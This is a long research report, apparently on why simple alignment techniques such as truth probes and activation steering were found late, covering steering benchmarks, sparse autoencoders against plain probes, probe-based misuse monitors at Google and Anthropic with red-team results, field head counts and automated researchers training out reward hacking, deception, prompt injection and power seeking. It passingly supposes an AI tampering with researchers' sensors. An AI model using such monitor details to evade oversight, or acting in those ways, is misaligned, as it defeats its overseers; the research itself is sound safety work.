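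The simple method looks weak at steering, where prompting scored nearly four times as high. The linear probe detected concepts as well as the difference vector but steered less than half as well, which agrees with what Marks and Tegmark found for truth directions.

ReFT-r1 shows that a single direction can do much more than plain subtraction achieves. Optimisation alone does not explain the gain, because Wu and colleagues also trained a vector only to make the desired answers more likely, much as Subramani's group did in 2022, and it had the lowest score of all, 0.026. The gain seems to come from training one direction both to detect a concept and to steer the model towards it.

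### How dependable steering is

The average steering score also indicates how often steering fails. An answer with at least 1 on all three marks has an overall score of at least 1, so an average of 0.239 means that at least three in four answers steered with a difference vector got a zero on at least one mark. Steering failed this often even though Wu and colleagues tuned its strength for each concept. They tried 14 strengths on ten instructions, chose the best strength using half of the instructions, and reported the score on the other half.

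The choice of layer made a large difference. On Gemma-2-2B, the difference vector scored 0.297 at layer 10 and 0.178 at layer 20. On Gemma-2-9B, it scored 0.322 at layer 20 and 0.158 at layer 31. With every steering method, stronger steering made the model worse at following the user's instruction. At the earlier layers, the concept also began to disappear from the answers when the steering was too strong. Turner's team had found the same sensitivity on GPT-2-XL, so it evidently wasn't a quirk of that older model.

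Prompting improved with the larger model, from an average of 0.71 to 1.07, while the difference vector stayed at 0.24. A prompt works only if the model can follow instructions, and GPT-2-XL hardly could. A difference vector would probably have compared better with prompting in 2020 than it did in 2025, and its advantage would have shrunk as chat models arrived. If so, the 42-month steering lag fell in the years when steering would have been most useful for controlling a model's output. This is a guess, because AxBench includes no model from that period.

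AxBench also tests only control that a person could request in words. A prompt can't replace a steering vector for screening training data or testing whether a model uses a direction. If steering is valued mainly as a research tool, the lag therefore mattered more than one would infer from the AxBench scores.

### Sparse autoencoders against plain probes

The SAE's low detection score is partly due to poor labels. The 500 concepts came from a language model's descriptions of the SAEs' own latents, and these descriptions often focused on particular words. When Wu and colleagues used the training examples to pick the best latent for each concept, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but steering did not improve.

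In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) looked for conditions that would favour SAEs. They collected 113 yes-no classification tasks, such as whether a sentence is grammatical or whether a headline made the front page, and ran them on Gemma-2-9B. Their SAE probes were linear classifiers that used only the 16 or 128 latents that differed most between the two classes. They expected these probes to do well when training data were scarce, imbalanced or mislabelled, or when the test texts differed from the training texts, because a classifier built on a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to learn spurious patterns.

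To keep the comparison fair, Kantamneni and colleagues chose a method for each task before seeing any test results. They tried several methods, kept the one that did best on validation data, and then scored it on the test set. They did this with and without SAE probes among the options. When data were plentiful, they selected an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and including SAE probes slightly lowered average performance. With scarce or lopsided data, they selected SAE probes for up to 40 tasks, but average performance still did not improve.

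Validation data would mislead when labels were wrong or test texts had been changed, so for these cases they compared an SAE probe directly with a plain linear one. The plain probe did better here too. One SAE latent scored 0.99 at detecting the phrase "living room" in English sentences, on the same scale as AxBench's detection scores, but only 0.64 when the sentences were in French, because it represented the English phrase more than the room.

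An Anthropic study from October 2024 had reported a slight advantage for SAE probes. It used each latent's highest value anywhere in the text, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues had used only the last token. Adopting the Anthropic method raised their SAE probes' win rate from 2.2% of tasks to 19.6%, but the plain probes in this comparison still used only the last token. Once the plain probes could also use the whole text, the SAE win rate dropped to 8.7%. This happened repeatedly during the project. In a companion post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the team describes being "initially tricked by promising results for SAEs" that disappeared once they had built a strong baseline.

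Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar result in 2025 on a task of more practical importance. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained probes on 4,046 prompts to detect whether a user wanted to do harm, and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other sources, including harmless ones that looked harmful. A plain linear probe scored 0.999 on the test prompts, and single SAE latents did much worse. Probes using about 20 latents fitted the training data but did clearly worse than the plain probe on the new sources. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

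The plain probe scored 0.999, so the experiment could show SAEs doing worse but hardly better. Smith and colleagues had inspected SAE latents and noticed that only the harmless training prompts contained questions. They removed this and other giveaways before the final comparison. They acknowledge that this favoured the plain probe, though they think they could have found the giveaways without SAEs, given more time.

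More recent work casts doubt on whether SAEs find a model's real features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested four SAE designs on artificial data made from features they had chosen. Three of the designs recovered only 7–9% of those features while accounting for about 71% of the variation in the data. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well without finding the features that produced them. This matters because much SAE research had measured progress by reconstruction quality.

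### Why the simple baselines came late

Kantamneni and colleagues tested eight SAE designs, published between October 2023 and December 2024, as probes. Newer designs did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant. Broad comparisons with plain probes appeared only in January and February 2025, about 15 months after the first of these designs. Plain probes were by then a standard tool, and anyone who could train an SAE could train one.

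The comparison with simple baselines also had a discovery lag, and a shortage of research time doesn't explain it well. The people who designed eight kinds of SAE had ample skill and computing power. They focused on making SAEs reconstruct activations more accurately, which was easy to measure. Anthropic's October 2024 study tested only one dataset. Smith and colleagues, who had worked extensively on SAEs, speculate that the field is "somewhat over invested" in them, and responded by shifting their team's effort to other problems.

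Working on SAEs may still have been a reasonable choice when people began. A researcher has to name a property before she can train a probe for it, whereas an SAE might reveal a concept that nobody had thought to label. Smith and colleagues accept that SAEs remain useful for this kind of exploration, and their own discovery about the questions in the data is an example.

In the discussion under their post, Sam Marks, co-author of *The Geometry of Truth*, objected to treating the probing results as a verdict on SAEs. He argued that even a perfect SAE might not produce classifiers that generalise better to new data. He thought the experiments instead tested whether a classifier generalises better when it depends on only a few sensible concepts. He added that a plain probe used only as a classifier is not really interpretability, so its success counts against the need for interpretability in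 general as much as against SAEs.

Marks attributes only about 35% of interpretability's value to discovering unexpected problems. He attributes more of it to cases where no available data can separate the behaviour people want from the behaviour they don't. One of his examples is essentially the vault problem, where supervised probes fail but a person who understands the parts of the computation might succeed.

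Marks and his colleagues had earlier shown this on a smaller problem. They removed a classifier's reliance on gender by deleting SAE latents that a person judged irrelevant, without labelled data that isolated gender. Somebody later found that deleting gendered words from the text also worked well. Marks accepts that this made the task a weaker demonstration than he had thought but maintains the argument still holds for harder cases. One of the DeepMind researchers doubted whether such cases would arise in practice if people put as much work into creating suitable data as into interpretability.

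These comparisons are mainly a reason to value plain probes more highly when estimating what was lost because of the lags. For properties that people can label, plain probes did at least as well as a method that needed far more resources. The comparisons did not include unsupervised methods like CCS.

### Probes as misuse monitors

AI companies monitor conversations for requests for help with cyberattacks or weapons. Using a second language model to read every conversation may double the cost if it is as capable as the first. A probe is far cheaper because it reuses activations the first model has already computed.

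Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that a linear probe on all layers of a model with 27 billion parameters takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. By their count, running even a small separate model, with 4 billion parameters, takes about 8 billion operations per token, or roughly 21,000 times as many.

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind examined whether probes are accurate enough at detecting cyberattack requests sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They compared the probes with Gemini models that read and judged the same prompts. Their error score combines missed attacks with false alarms, and counts a false alarm on an ordinary request ten times as heavily as a missed attack because nearly all requests are harmless.

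| Monitor | Attacks missed in very long prompts | False alarms on ordinary very long prompts | Overall weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 8.63% |
| Selected probe, best short stretch of text | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a monitor | 6.1% | 0.7% | 2.04% |

The selected probe performed close to Flash at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost, though the margins of error are wide enough that the two are best described as comparable. Kramár and colleagues also combined them, using the probe for clear cases and passing uncertain ones to Flash. With about 8% of requests passed on, the combination had a lower measured error than either alone. These results informed the probes Google has since put into the public versions of Gemini.

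Anthropic built its monitor for conversations about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. On about 7,000 recorded attempts to extract information about these weapons, a linear probe did nearly as well as a finetuned version of the language model Claude Haiku 4.5, and better than a monitor about a third of that size. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific questions than either of those monitors. The probe and the Haiku monitor tended to make different mistakes, so averaging their scores worked better than using either one alone.

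Anthropic's final system runs the probe on every conversation and runs the Haiku monitor when the probe's score passes a threshold. Anthropic ran this system alongside real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic for a month, starting in December 2025. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the Haiku monitor, and the whole system flagged 0.05% of the traffic.

| System | Computing cost, relative to the previous generation | Share of traffic refused |
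|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100% | 0.073% |
| One language model reading each whole exchange | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small language model first, larger one if needed | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe first, language model if needed | 3.5% | 0.050% |

Replacing the small language model with a probe cut the cost by a factor of eight, while the refusal rate rose slightly. Cunningham and colleagues describe the final system as the most robust of the four because testers found one serious failure in about 198,000 attempts. The system in the second row had two in 226,000. With so few failures, that difference could easily be chance, whereas the cost saving is much better established.

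### From a first trial to a working system

The plain linear probe in the Gemini comparison had about three times the error of Flash, and much of the work went into closing that gap. One problem was that averaging over a long prompt dilutes the signal from a short harmful passage. Suppose ten tokens out of 1,000 make up a harmful request. If those ten score 5 each and the others score −1, the average is −0.94, which looks harmless. Taking the highest score instead of the average finds the request, but then one odd passage in a harmless document can cause a false alarm, as the second row of the Gemini table shows. The selected probe learns which tokens deserve more weight, computes a weighted average within every stretch of ten tokens, and takes the highest of these averages.

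Kramár and colleagues also solved the problem by training a probe on very long prompts, which gave an error of 2.38%. But training cost 22 times as much, because a single prompt could contain a million tokens and the saved activations no longer fitted in the processors' memory. They also trained every design from 100 random starting points. Picking the best starting point helped a little, but much less than choosing a better design.

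Anthropic had a different difficulty, because its probe has to judge an answer while the model is still writing it. The training labels apply to whole conversations. If two conversations begin identically and only one becomes harmful, ordinary training pushes the probe towards a probability of one half on the shared opening, although nothing harmful has happened yet. Cunningham and colleagues therefore gave each position t in the text a weight in the training loss:

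weight = e^(z_t) / Σ e^(z)

Here z_t is the probe's score at position t, and the sum runs over all positions. With just two positions, scoring −2 and 2, the weights are 0.02 and 0.98. The probe can then score the opening as harmless with almost no penalty, and training concentrates on the positions with the highest scores. Averaging the scores over 16 tokens kept a single strange token from ending a conversation. The weighting and the averaging both improved the probe, and so did reading all the layers instead of one.

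The final system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* took far more labour than a first trial of a simple technique. The paper has 29 authors, and testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours trying to defeat the system. An extra researcher with a free afternoon could have produced the first truth probe sooner, but could not have done the same for this system.

Much of the engineering could not have started earlier. GPT-2-XL could take in only 1,024 tokens, so nobody in 2020 had to find one bad passage among a million, and the model could not have helped much with a weapon. A truth probe in 2020 would have given researchers earlier practice with the method, but it probably would not have led to a working misuse monitor much sooner.

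The delay caused a more measurable loss later, when companies built monitors out of language models before they had working probes. Anthropic's earlier design, published in 2025, added 23% to the cost of running the model it protected, and Cunningham and colleagues say this limited where the company could use it. They described the cheaper system in January 2026, so for this use the delay meant about a year of more expensive monitoring.

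## Head counts, parallel discoveries and waiting times

Very few people worked on alignment during the three lags, which lasted between 37 and 42 months on the longer estimates. This is the most natural explanation for why experiments that needed few resources were not run sooner, although a larger group of researchers was studying the internals of language models over the same period and did not run them either.

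### How many people worked on alignment

Nobody keeps a register of alignment researchers, so every figure is an estimate.

| Year | Technical researchers | Method |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | About 30 | Rough guess, made in 2022 |
| 2020 | About 50 | Press report |
| 2021 | Fewer than 100 | Figure from a talk |
| 2022 | About 100 | Ten groups of about ten people |
| 2022 | 277 (range 99 to 558) | Staff of listed organisations, plus about 80 people outside them |
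| 2025 | 620 | Staff of 68 listed organisations |

The same author made the counts of 277 and 620. Both are in full-time equivalents, so two half-time researchers count as one. He listed every safety organisation he could find and estimated its staff, mostly from its website. Critics replied that this measures employment at safety organisations rather than work on safety. It leaves out academics who don't describe their work as safety research, and it missed several Chinese groups.

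Head counts depend heavily on which jobs are counted as safety work. *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, a March 2026 column in Mint, reports a search of LinkedIn profiles and other web pages by the firm Glass.ai. The search found 373 people in safety roles among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. The 2025 count has only 85 technical researchers at the first three companies and does not list xAI. Glass.ai included people who work on security or on protecting users' mental health, which explains some of the difference. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all said Glass.ai's figure was too low but gave no figures of their own.

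The early head counts are the least certain. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* puts the field at about 100 researchers when OpenAI introduced GPT-1 in 2018, which is hard to reconcile with counts of 30 in 2017 and 50 in 2020. Adding up the 2025 staff of every listed organisation founded by 2017 gives a similar figure, 110, but this assumes each organisation was as large in 2017 as in 2025, and most were probably smaller.

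The relevant number is even smaller for probes and steering. The 2025 list gives each organisation one main research area, and those under interpretability, the study of how models work inside, have 122 staff in total. All of these organisations were founded in 2021 or later. Some people elsewhere did such work earlier, including Chris Olah's group at OpenAI, but when GPT-2-XL came out in November 2019, probably tens of alignment researchers at most might have thought of examining the model's internals.

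The number of published safety papers followed a similar trend. For a recent dataset, a language model used titles and abstracts to classify every paper accepted at three large machine-learning conferences. It found 9 safety papers in 2019, 48 in 2022, 101 in 2023 and 370 in 2024. The dataset excludes forum posts, where activation addition first appeared.

### Methods in one community, questions in another

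To understand the three lags, it is better to compare the 300 alignment researchers of 2022 with the researchers in natural language processing (NLP) who studied what language models represent. People often compare them with the 100,000 researchers in machine learning as a whole, but most of those never looked inside a language model.

There seems to be no head count of this group, but its output was large. In 2020, Anna Rogers and colleagues reviewed more than 150 studies of one model, Google's BERT. By comparison, the three machine-learning conferences accepted 35 safety papers on all subjects in 2019 and 2020 combined. In *From Insights to Actions*, Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024) traced citations to and from every paper at the two main NLP conferences from 2018 to 2023, and found that interpretability work was central to the field and well cited outside its own area. Their citation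 network contains over 185,000 papers, only some of which are about interpretability.

Plenty of people could fit a linear probe. One hypothesis is that few of them were in contact with the alignment researchers who were asking questions such as whether a model represents its own answer as false. If so, total research hours were not the limit, and a joint workshop in 2020 might have shortened the lag more than another fifty researchers would have.

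The two communities were separate. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) write in *Mechanistic?* that the "mechanistic" interpretability movement, which is close to alignment, formed in parallel to the older NLP one. According to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), NLP researchers were at first mostly unaware of the mechanistic work. When the two groups met, many NLP researchers complained that the newcomers were "rediscovering" methods that NLP had already adopted and refined. The newcomers replied that their detailed accounts of mechanisms gave deeper insight. Probing spread to the mechanistic community, and people now often class it as a mechanistic method.

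The hypothesis fits CCS best. Its question came from alignment, in the 2021 report *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, and its calculation was close to one that Bolukbasi and colleagues had used on word vectors in 2016. Dan Klein, an NLP professor, and Jacob Steinhardt, who works on safety, were among the four people who wrote the CCS paper. The paper also contained the first truth probe trained with labels, so this collaboration between people from both fields produced two of the three techniques at once.

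Truth probes fit less well, because NLP researchers had their own reasons to care about false statements. Azaria and Mitchell, for example, didn't need a theory of deceptive AI to want a filter for a model's errors.

Steering hardly fits this pattern. Controlling the sentiment or topic of generated text was already an NLP problem, and Plug and Play Language Models had tackled it in December 2019 by changing GPT-2's activations. NLP researchers had the question, the model and most of the method for more than three years, but none of them published the idea of subtracting one prompt's activations from another's. It isn't clear that better communication with alignment researchers would have helped them, though communication with people who worked on image generators might have.

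### A model of the wait

A simple model shows how much a larger field could have shortened the lags. Suppose N people are able to try an idea, and each has a small chance r of trying it in any given year. The field then makes Nr attempts a year on average, and the expected wait for the first is 1/(Nr) years.

If r = 0.005, each person has a 1 in 200 chance per year of discovering the idea. The expected wait is 1/(50 × 0.005) = 4 years with 50 people and eight months with 300. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured r for any research idea.

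Now suppose that no attempt can succeed until something else arrives, such as a good enough model or a concept that makes the experiment thinkable. If that takes a fixed time T, the expected wait is

T + 1/(Nr)

| People | Wait if T = 0 | Wait if T = 3 years |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4 years | 7 years |
| 300 | 8 months | 3 years 8 months |
| 600 | 4 months | 3 years 4 months |

Adding people shortens only the second term. Doubling the field from 300 to 600 people halves the wait when nothing is missing, but cuts it by only 9% when T is three years.

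One lag provides very little information about N or r, because waits of this kind vary enormously. With 50 people and an expected wait of four years, there is a 22% chance that somebody tries the idea within the first year and a 14% chance that nobody has tried it after eight. If the observed wait is 42 months, the 95% confidence interval for the expected wait runs from 11 months to well over a century. Three lags narrow this range somewhat, but they are far from independent.

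The model also assumes that everyone is interchangeable. In practice, a few people have a much higher r than the rest. The author of the 2022 head count found this pattern in posts on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment research. The number of people who had published X posts in six months was roughly

80 / X^2.3

which gives 80 people with one post, 16 with two and 6 with three. If the field doubles and the newcomers resemble the people already there, each of these numbers doubles, and so does total output. That is how the model treats N. But twice as many posts need not mean twice as much progress, as he points out, and a field that has already attracted its most productive people would gain less from growing.

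The model also cannot distinguish a shortage of people from a shortage of the right knowledge. If only one researcher in ten knows about both probes and the problem of latent knowledge, teaching another tenth of researchers about both has the same effect on the wait as doubling the field, and costs far less.

### What each explanation predicts

Each of the four explanations for a lag corresponds to a different part of the model and should leave different evidence in the record.

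| Explanation | Part of the model | Expected trace |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody had the idea | Long T | A trial follows soon after the idea, however many people there are, and later work goes back to one source |
| Too few people or hours | Small N | People had the idea but left it on a list, and waits shorten as the field grows |
| Attention elsewhere | Small r | Capable people ignored the idea or expected it to fail, and one success brings many more |
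| Something was still missing | Long T | Several groups succeed soon after a model or tool arrives, and the technique fails on older models |

The clearest sign of a labour shortage comes after the first steering result. Turner's team had thought of averaging over many prompts by May 2023, but the averaged version did not appear until December. During those seven months, people had the idea, the model and the motive, and only had to collect the examples and run the tests.

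There is no such list before May 2023. Burns says CCS was delayed because people thought the problem looked impossible, which fits the row on attention. The last row fits steering worst, because steering works on a model from 2019.

### The cluster of 2022 and 2023

After years with little activity, results based on directions in activation space appeared in quick succession. This report has already covered several, but three more belong with them.

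In October 2023, Todd and colleagues published work on function vectors, which make a model carry out a task. If a prompt lists countries with their capitals, the activations at the end of the prompt contain information about that task. A vector extracted from many such prompts can make the model answer "London" when given only "England:". Todd and colleagues used a fairly complicated extraction method, with a plain average of the activations as their baseline.

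Liu and colleagues introduced in-context vectors in November 2023. The method takes pairs of texts, such as rude sentences and polite rewrites, and condenses the differences between their activations into one vector. This vector shifts the model's style without any examples in the prompt.

The last of the three is mean-centring. In *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023) wanted to steer models towards properties that have no clear opposite, such as the fantasy genre. Averaging the activations over fantasy stories gives a vector, but a model's activations all share a large offset in one direction, which dominates the average. They therefore subtracted the average over ordinary text. If fantasy stories average (5, 9) and ordinary text averages (3, 9), the steering vector is (2, 0).

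Before the subtraction, the vectors for fantasy, science fiction and sports were all closest to the same words, including "unthinkable" and "enormous". After it, the fantasy vector was closest to "enchanted" and "mystical". On six function-vector tasks, the subtraction raised GPT-J's accuracy at one layer from 29.2% to 45.7%, although it did not help at every layer.

| Date | Result |
|---|---|
| May 2022 | Subramani and colleagues steer GPT-2 with optimised vectors |
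| December 2022 | CCS, with a labelled truth probe for comparison |
| March 2023 | Nanda finds the Othello board with linear probes |
| April 2023 | Azaria and Mitchell's truth classifier |
| May 2023 | Activation addition |
| June 2023 | Inference-Time Intervention |
| October 2023 | *The Geometry of Truth*; function vectors |
| November 2023 | In-context vectors |
| December 2023 | Mean-centring; averaged steering vectors on Llama 2 |

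Mu and Viswanath improved word vectors by mean-centring them, or subtracting their average, in 2018. Ethayarajh reported the offset that mean-centring removes in language models' activations in 2019. When Jorgensen and colleagues applied mean-centring to steering vectors, they ran several of their experiments on the smallest GPT-2, also from 2019. But improving a steering vector makes sense only once people are steering, so the relevant wait began in May 2023 and lasted seven months. A long delay in finding one technique can also delay a series of small improvements to it.

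### Why the results came together

The sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1961 that scientific discoveries are normally made by several people independently. He thought many apparently single discoveries would have been multiple if rivals had not stopped work once the result was published. He and Elinor Barber examined 264 multiple discoveries, of which 179 had two discoverers and 51 had three. Merton's theory of genius also fits the waiting-time model. In his view, a great scientist makes many discoveries that other people would have made separately. Lord Kelvin took part in at least 32 multiples, so he did the work of many colleagues, each of whom could have replaced him on one discovery. In the model's terms, Kelvin had a very high r, and enough ordinary researchers could have made up for his absence.

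By that reasoning, a cluster of independent results is evidence that the discovery didn't require a unique insight. But most of the 2023 results were not independent. Jorgensen and colleagues, for example, cite Turner, Li and Subramani as the start of the approach they improve. The best candidate for a parallel discovery is activation addition and Inference-Time Intervention, which two teams developed separately and published less than a month apart.

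The 2022 head count offers a way to check whether growth in the field alone could have produced that pair. It implies growth of about 28% a year. If attempts at steering grew at the same rate, and one attempt was expected between November 2019 and May 2023, the rate in May 2023 would have been 0.43 attempts a year. The chance of a second team publishing within a month would then have been about 4%. This calculation is rough, the coincidence was chosen for testing because it was striking, and conference deadlines bunch publication dates. Even so, the result suggests that something besides head count had changed shortly before.

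New open models explain part of the cluster, because truth probes worked much better on LLaMA than on OPT. The new models can't explain activation addition, which ran on GPT-2-XL, or mean-centring.

Better tools, such as the TransformerLens library, plausibly contributed. People are more likely to run an experiment that takes an hour than one that takes a week, particularly when they expect it to fail. In the model, better tools raise r for everybody at once, so they would produce a cluster even though the library was not strictly necessary.

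OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and the CCS paper appeared about a week later, so the work predates the surge of interest. Li and colleagues' Othello study dates from October. ChatGPT could have influenced the work published in late 2023. The jump from 101 safety papers in 2023 to 370 in 2024 is what you would expect if many researchers changed subject in those months.

The early results probably also raised r. Turner's maze work drew on research on "truth vectors", and Inference-Time Intervention tested a CCS direction among others. Neither steering team relied on the other's work, but both were working when directions inside a network had begun to look worth trying. This fits the explanation that researchers' attention had been elsewhere. It fits almost as well with the explanation that an idea was missing, if that idea was the general one that models represent concepts such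 as truth as directions.

Another possibility is that the ideas were in print and nobody read them. In a 2015 analysis of more than 22 million papers, Qing Ke and colleagues studied "sleeping beauties", papers that were recognised late. They scored each paper by drawing a straight line from its citations in its first year to those in its peak year. For every year in between, they took the shortfall below the line, divided it by that year's citations (or by one if there were none) and added up the results. A paper with yearly citations of 0, 0, 0, 0 and 8 scores 2 + 4 + 6 = 12, and one that climbs steadily to 8 scores zero.

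Ke and colleagues found no clear boundary between sleeping beauties and ordinary papers, and the most extreme cases often began to attract citations when another field took them up. One of these was Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on principal component analysis, the method behind the simpler version of CCS. By contrast, the precursors of steering, Mikolov's word arithmetic and the work by Bolukbasi and colleagues on gender directions, were famous almost at once. Researchers thought of these results as facts about word vectors.

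### Had anyone searched the simple paths?

In 2023, Chris Leong argued that alignment researchers had been overlooking simple ideas. When he entered the field, people believed that only a genius could make progress, and he thought this belief still led them to overcomplicate their work. As evidence, he listed recent successes, including CCS, activation addition, Nanda's Othello result and a lie detector by Pacchiardi and colleagues. The detector asks a model further questions after a suspect answer and fits a simple classifier to the replies. It also worked on models other than the one that supplied its training data.

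Leong accepted that getting the details right takes enormous effort and that choosing the question takes skill. He noted that all his examples came from experimental research, and thought that simple answers to the more philosophical problems would probably have turned up already. He still concluded that it would be a mistake to assume people have "already looked very hard for simple paths forward".

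He used CCS as an example of an idea that looks less miraculous on reflection. At first he could not imagine how anyone had thought of it, but later he saw how someone could have. If networks are more linear than people expect, it is natural to look for a direction, and linear probes are a known way to find one. To find the direction for truth without labels, one asks what properties truth has, and consistency is among the first to come to mind.

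But Leong worked out this route after he knew where it led. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff described an obscure historical conflict and told some readers how it ended. They rated that ending as more foreseeable than other readers did, even when he asked them to ignore what they knew. Leong's route also leaves out the wrong turns. If each of four steps offers three plausible choices, there are 81 routes, and Burns saw "no signs of life" for some time on the one that turned out to be right.

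Records from before the result are a better guide. Turner's estimate of the chance that steering would work had dipped to 35%, and a reviewer of CCS had expected it to fail. An informed person could reasonably have doubted either method. But a 35% chance of an important result easily justifies an afternoon's work, so these records support Leong's view that the steering experiment was worth trying.

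A more damaging gap in his argument is that he lists only successes. Nobody has counted the simple ideas that people tried and abandoned. Nanda's core work on Othello took about 20 hours. If every attempt took that long, each success would take 40 hours if one idea in two worked, but 2,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work, if one in a hundred did. At the lower rate, a field of 50 people could produce very few successes. Alignment researchers seldom write up their failures, even though their field has fewer journals to reject null results than most sciences. Automated researchers can log every attempt, so they could eventually supply this count.

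Some of the successes also look less impressive now. Leong included sparse autoencoders among them, but these later did no better than plain probes at classification. CCS turned out to pick up irrelevant features easily.

The missing count weakens any claim that simple ideas usually work. It is less of a problem for Leong's narrower claim that people had not searched for such ideas. The 42-month lag alone supports that claim for steering.

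### Wentworth's objection

A sharper challenge is that success with simple methods reflects what researchers find easy and is weak evidence of what alignment needs. John Wentworth's *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) compares most safety researchers to the drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because the light is better there.

Wentworth explains this partly by selection. He imagines Alice, who spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, correctly sees that she is making no progress, and moves to policy work. Bob spends the same months on a more tractable topic and produces some results, so he stays and funders keep paying him. It is hard to measure whether Bob's work will matter, and the field gradually fills with people like him.

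His other mechanism works within a single person. Carol, also studying latent knowledge, realises that an AI system could tamper with the sensors researchers rely on for feedback. She can't see how to start on that problem, so she turns, almost by reflex, to an easier one. Afterwards she justifies the switch, for example on the grounds that the easier version will still be useful. Wentworth thinks the remedy is to recruit people with roughly the skills of a physics postdoc, who can see how to approach the hard problems. On this view the field is short of insight, and more hours from the people it now attracts would mostly produce more work on easier problems.

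Wentworth's description of researchers who prefer easy work fits the field after 2022 better than the years in which the lags arose. Subtracting one set of activations from another is a very easy experiment, so such researchers should have tried it early. The lags probably arose because much alignment work in 2019 was theoretical. One commenter on the post called the long wait before working with real models the field's biggest mistake.

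His premise that most of the field is working on the wrong things is also open to dispute. He refers readers to other posts for the argument behind it. A later reviewer replied that much of what he calls streetlighting is people sensibly prioritising tractable problems, and that he was wrong about the technical background of people in MATS, a large training programme. The review also cites Leo Gao's point that most work in many fields is poor, but that a few people do good work anyway.

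It can also be hard to tell at the time which work is under the streetlight. Another commenter recalled that many academics disliked GPT-2, and that hardly anyone noticed the first paper on how language models improve with scale. In 2019, nobody could be sure whether a program that wrote passable stories was a step towards general intelligence or just a novelty. The commenter thought interpretability might be in the same position now. Wentworth largely agreed about interpretability, and wrote that it would plausibly be on track to handle the core problems if the field had ten times as long as it seems to have.

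A more sympathetic reviewer found the idea of flinching insightful but doubted that everyone should work directly on the central problem, since good researchers can also follow their curiosity. Activation addition is a fair example, as it came out of a project studying a neural network that moved a simulated mouse through a maze to reach cheese.

Wentworth's argument is strongest against the assumption that a simple method must have been valuable to find. But a simple method can be used on a hard problem. Burns applied a linear probe to latent knowledge, the problem that defeats Alice and makes Carol flinch. He set aside the worst case and asked what would work on existing models, which is close to the first excuse on Wentworth's list. The probe did not solve the problem, but it gave Farquhar and colleagues a specific method to test, and their experiments showed where it failed.

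## Experiments with automated alignment researchers

If a shortage of researcher hours delayed the discovery of the three techniques, researchers should be able to use cheap AI labour to find other simple methods that people have missed. In 2026, two teams working with Anthropic gave AI agents alignment problems and let them work for days. These agents were language models that could search the web, write and run code, and decide what to try next.

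### Ten behaviours and a score

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) described agents that trained ten kinds of bad behaviour out of small language models. This Chen is not the one who worked on persona vectors. A later version of the paper has a more cautious title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*.

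For each behaviour, four agents first surveyed the published methods. Five more, running Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, repeating these steps:

1. Read the survey and the other agents' results, and choose a method.
2. Write a short paper describing the method before seeing any results.
3. Submit the code to a language model that checks it against the rules. A method may not copy answers from a stronger model or use any benchmark data.
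4. Train the target model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor.
5. Send the trained model to a separate program for scoring, and post the result to a shared forum.

The program scored each method on three to five benchmarks. For each one it calculated

share of gap closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

A model that improves from 0.4 to 0.7 on a benchmark has closed half the gap to a perfect score. The overall score is the geometric mean of the shares of the gap closed on each benchmark, which for three benchmarks is the cube root of their product. Shares of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.08 give 0.27, compared with an ordinary average of 0.36. A single share of zero makes the overall score zero, so an agent had to improve on every benchmark.

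The agents tried between 44 and 221 methods for each behaviour. Chen and colleagues report these scores for the best ones:

| Behaviour | What the model does wrong | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a flawed measure of success | 96% |
| Deception | Says what it knows to be false when pressured | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the data it is processing | 79% |
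| Jailbreaks | Complies with a disguised harmful request | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions for needless advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39% |
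| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

These scores come from the benchmarks the agents were trying to improve, so they somewhat overstate how well the methods work. But the top-ranked method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents never saw, for all ten behaviours. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. They also mostly persisted in audits, where another language model generates scenarios to provoke the bad behaviour.

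The winning methods lowered the model's instruction-following score for all ten behaviours, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Chen and colleagues had rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions, but their check used a few hundred test questions, too few to detect smaller losses.

Extra hours of search brought smaller and smaller gains. On average, the best score reached about 80% of its final value in the first quarter of a run. In a larger experiment, twelve agents spent a week on a model with 72 billion parameters. They found their best acceptable method 80 hours before the end, and none of the 112 later submissions improved on it. The audits suggest that some of the late gains meant little. On deception, where a lower score is safer, the untrained model scored 7.5 and the winning method 5.7, but a method from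 the middle of the ranking scored 5.4. Chen and colleagues audited only two behaviours, so the pattern may not be general.

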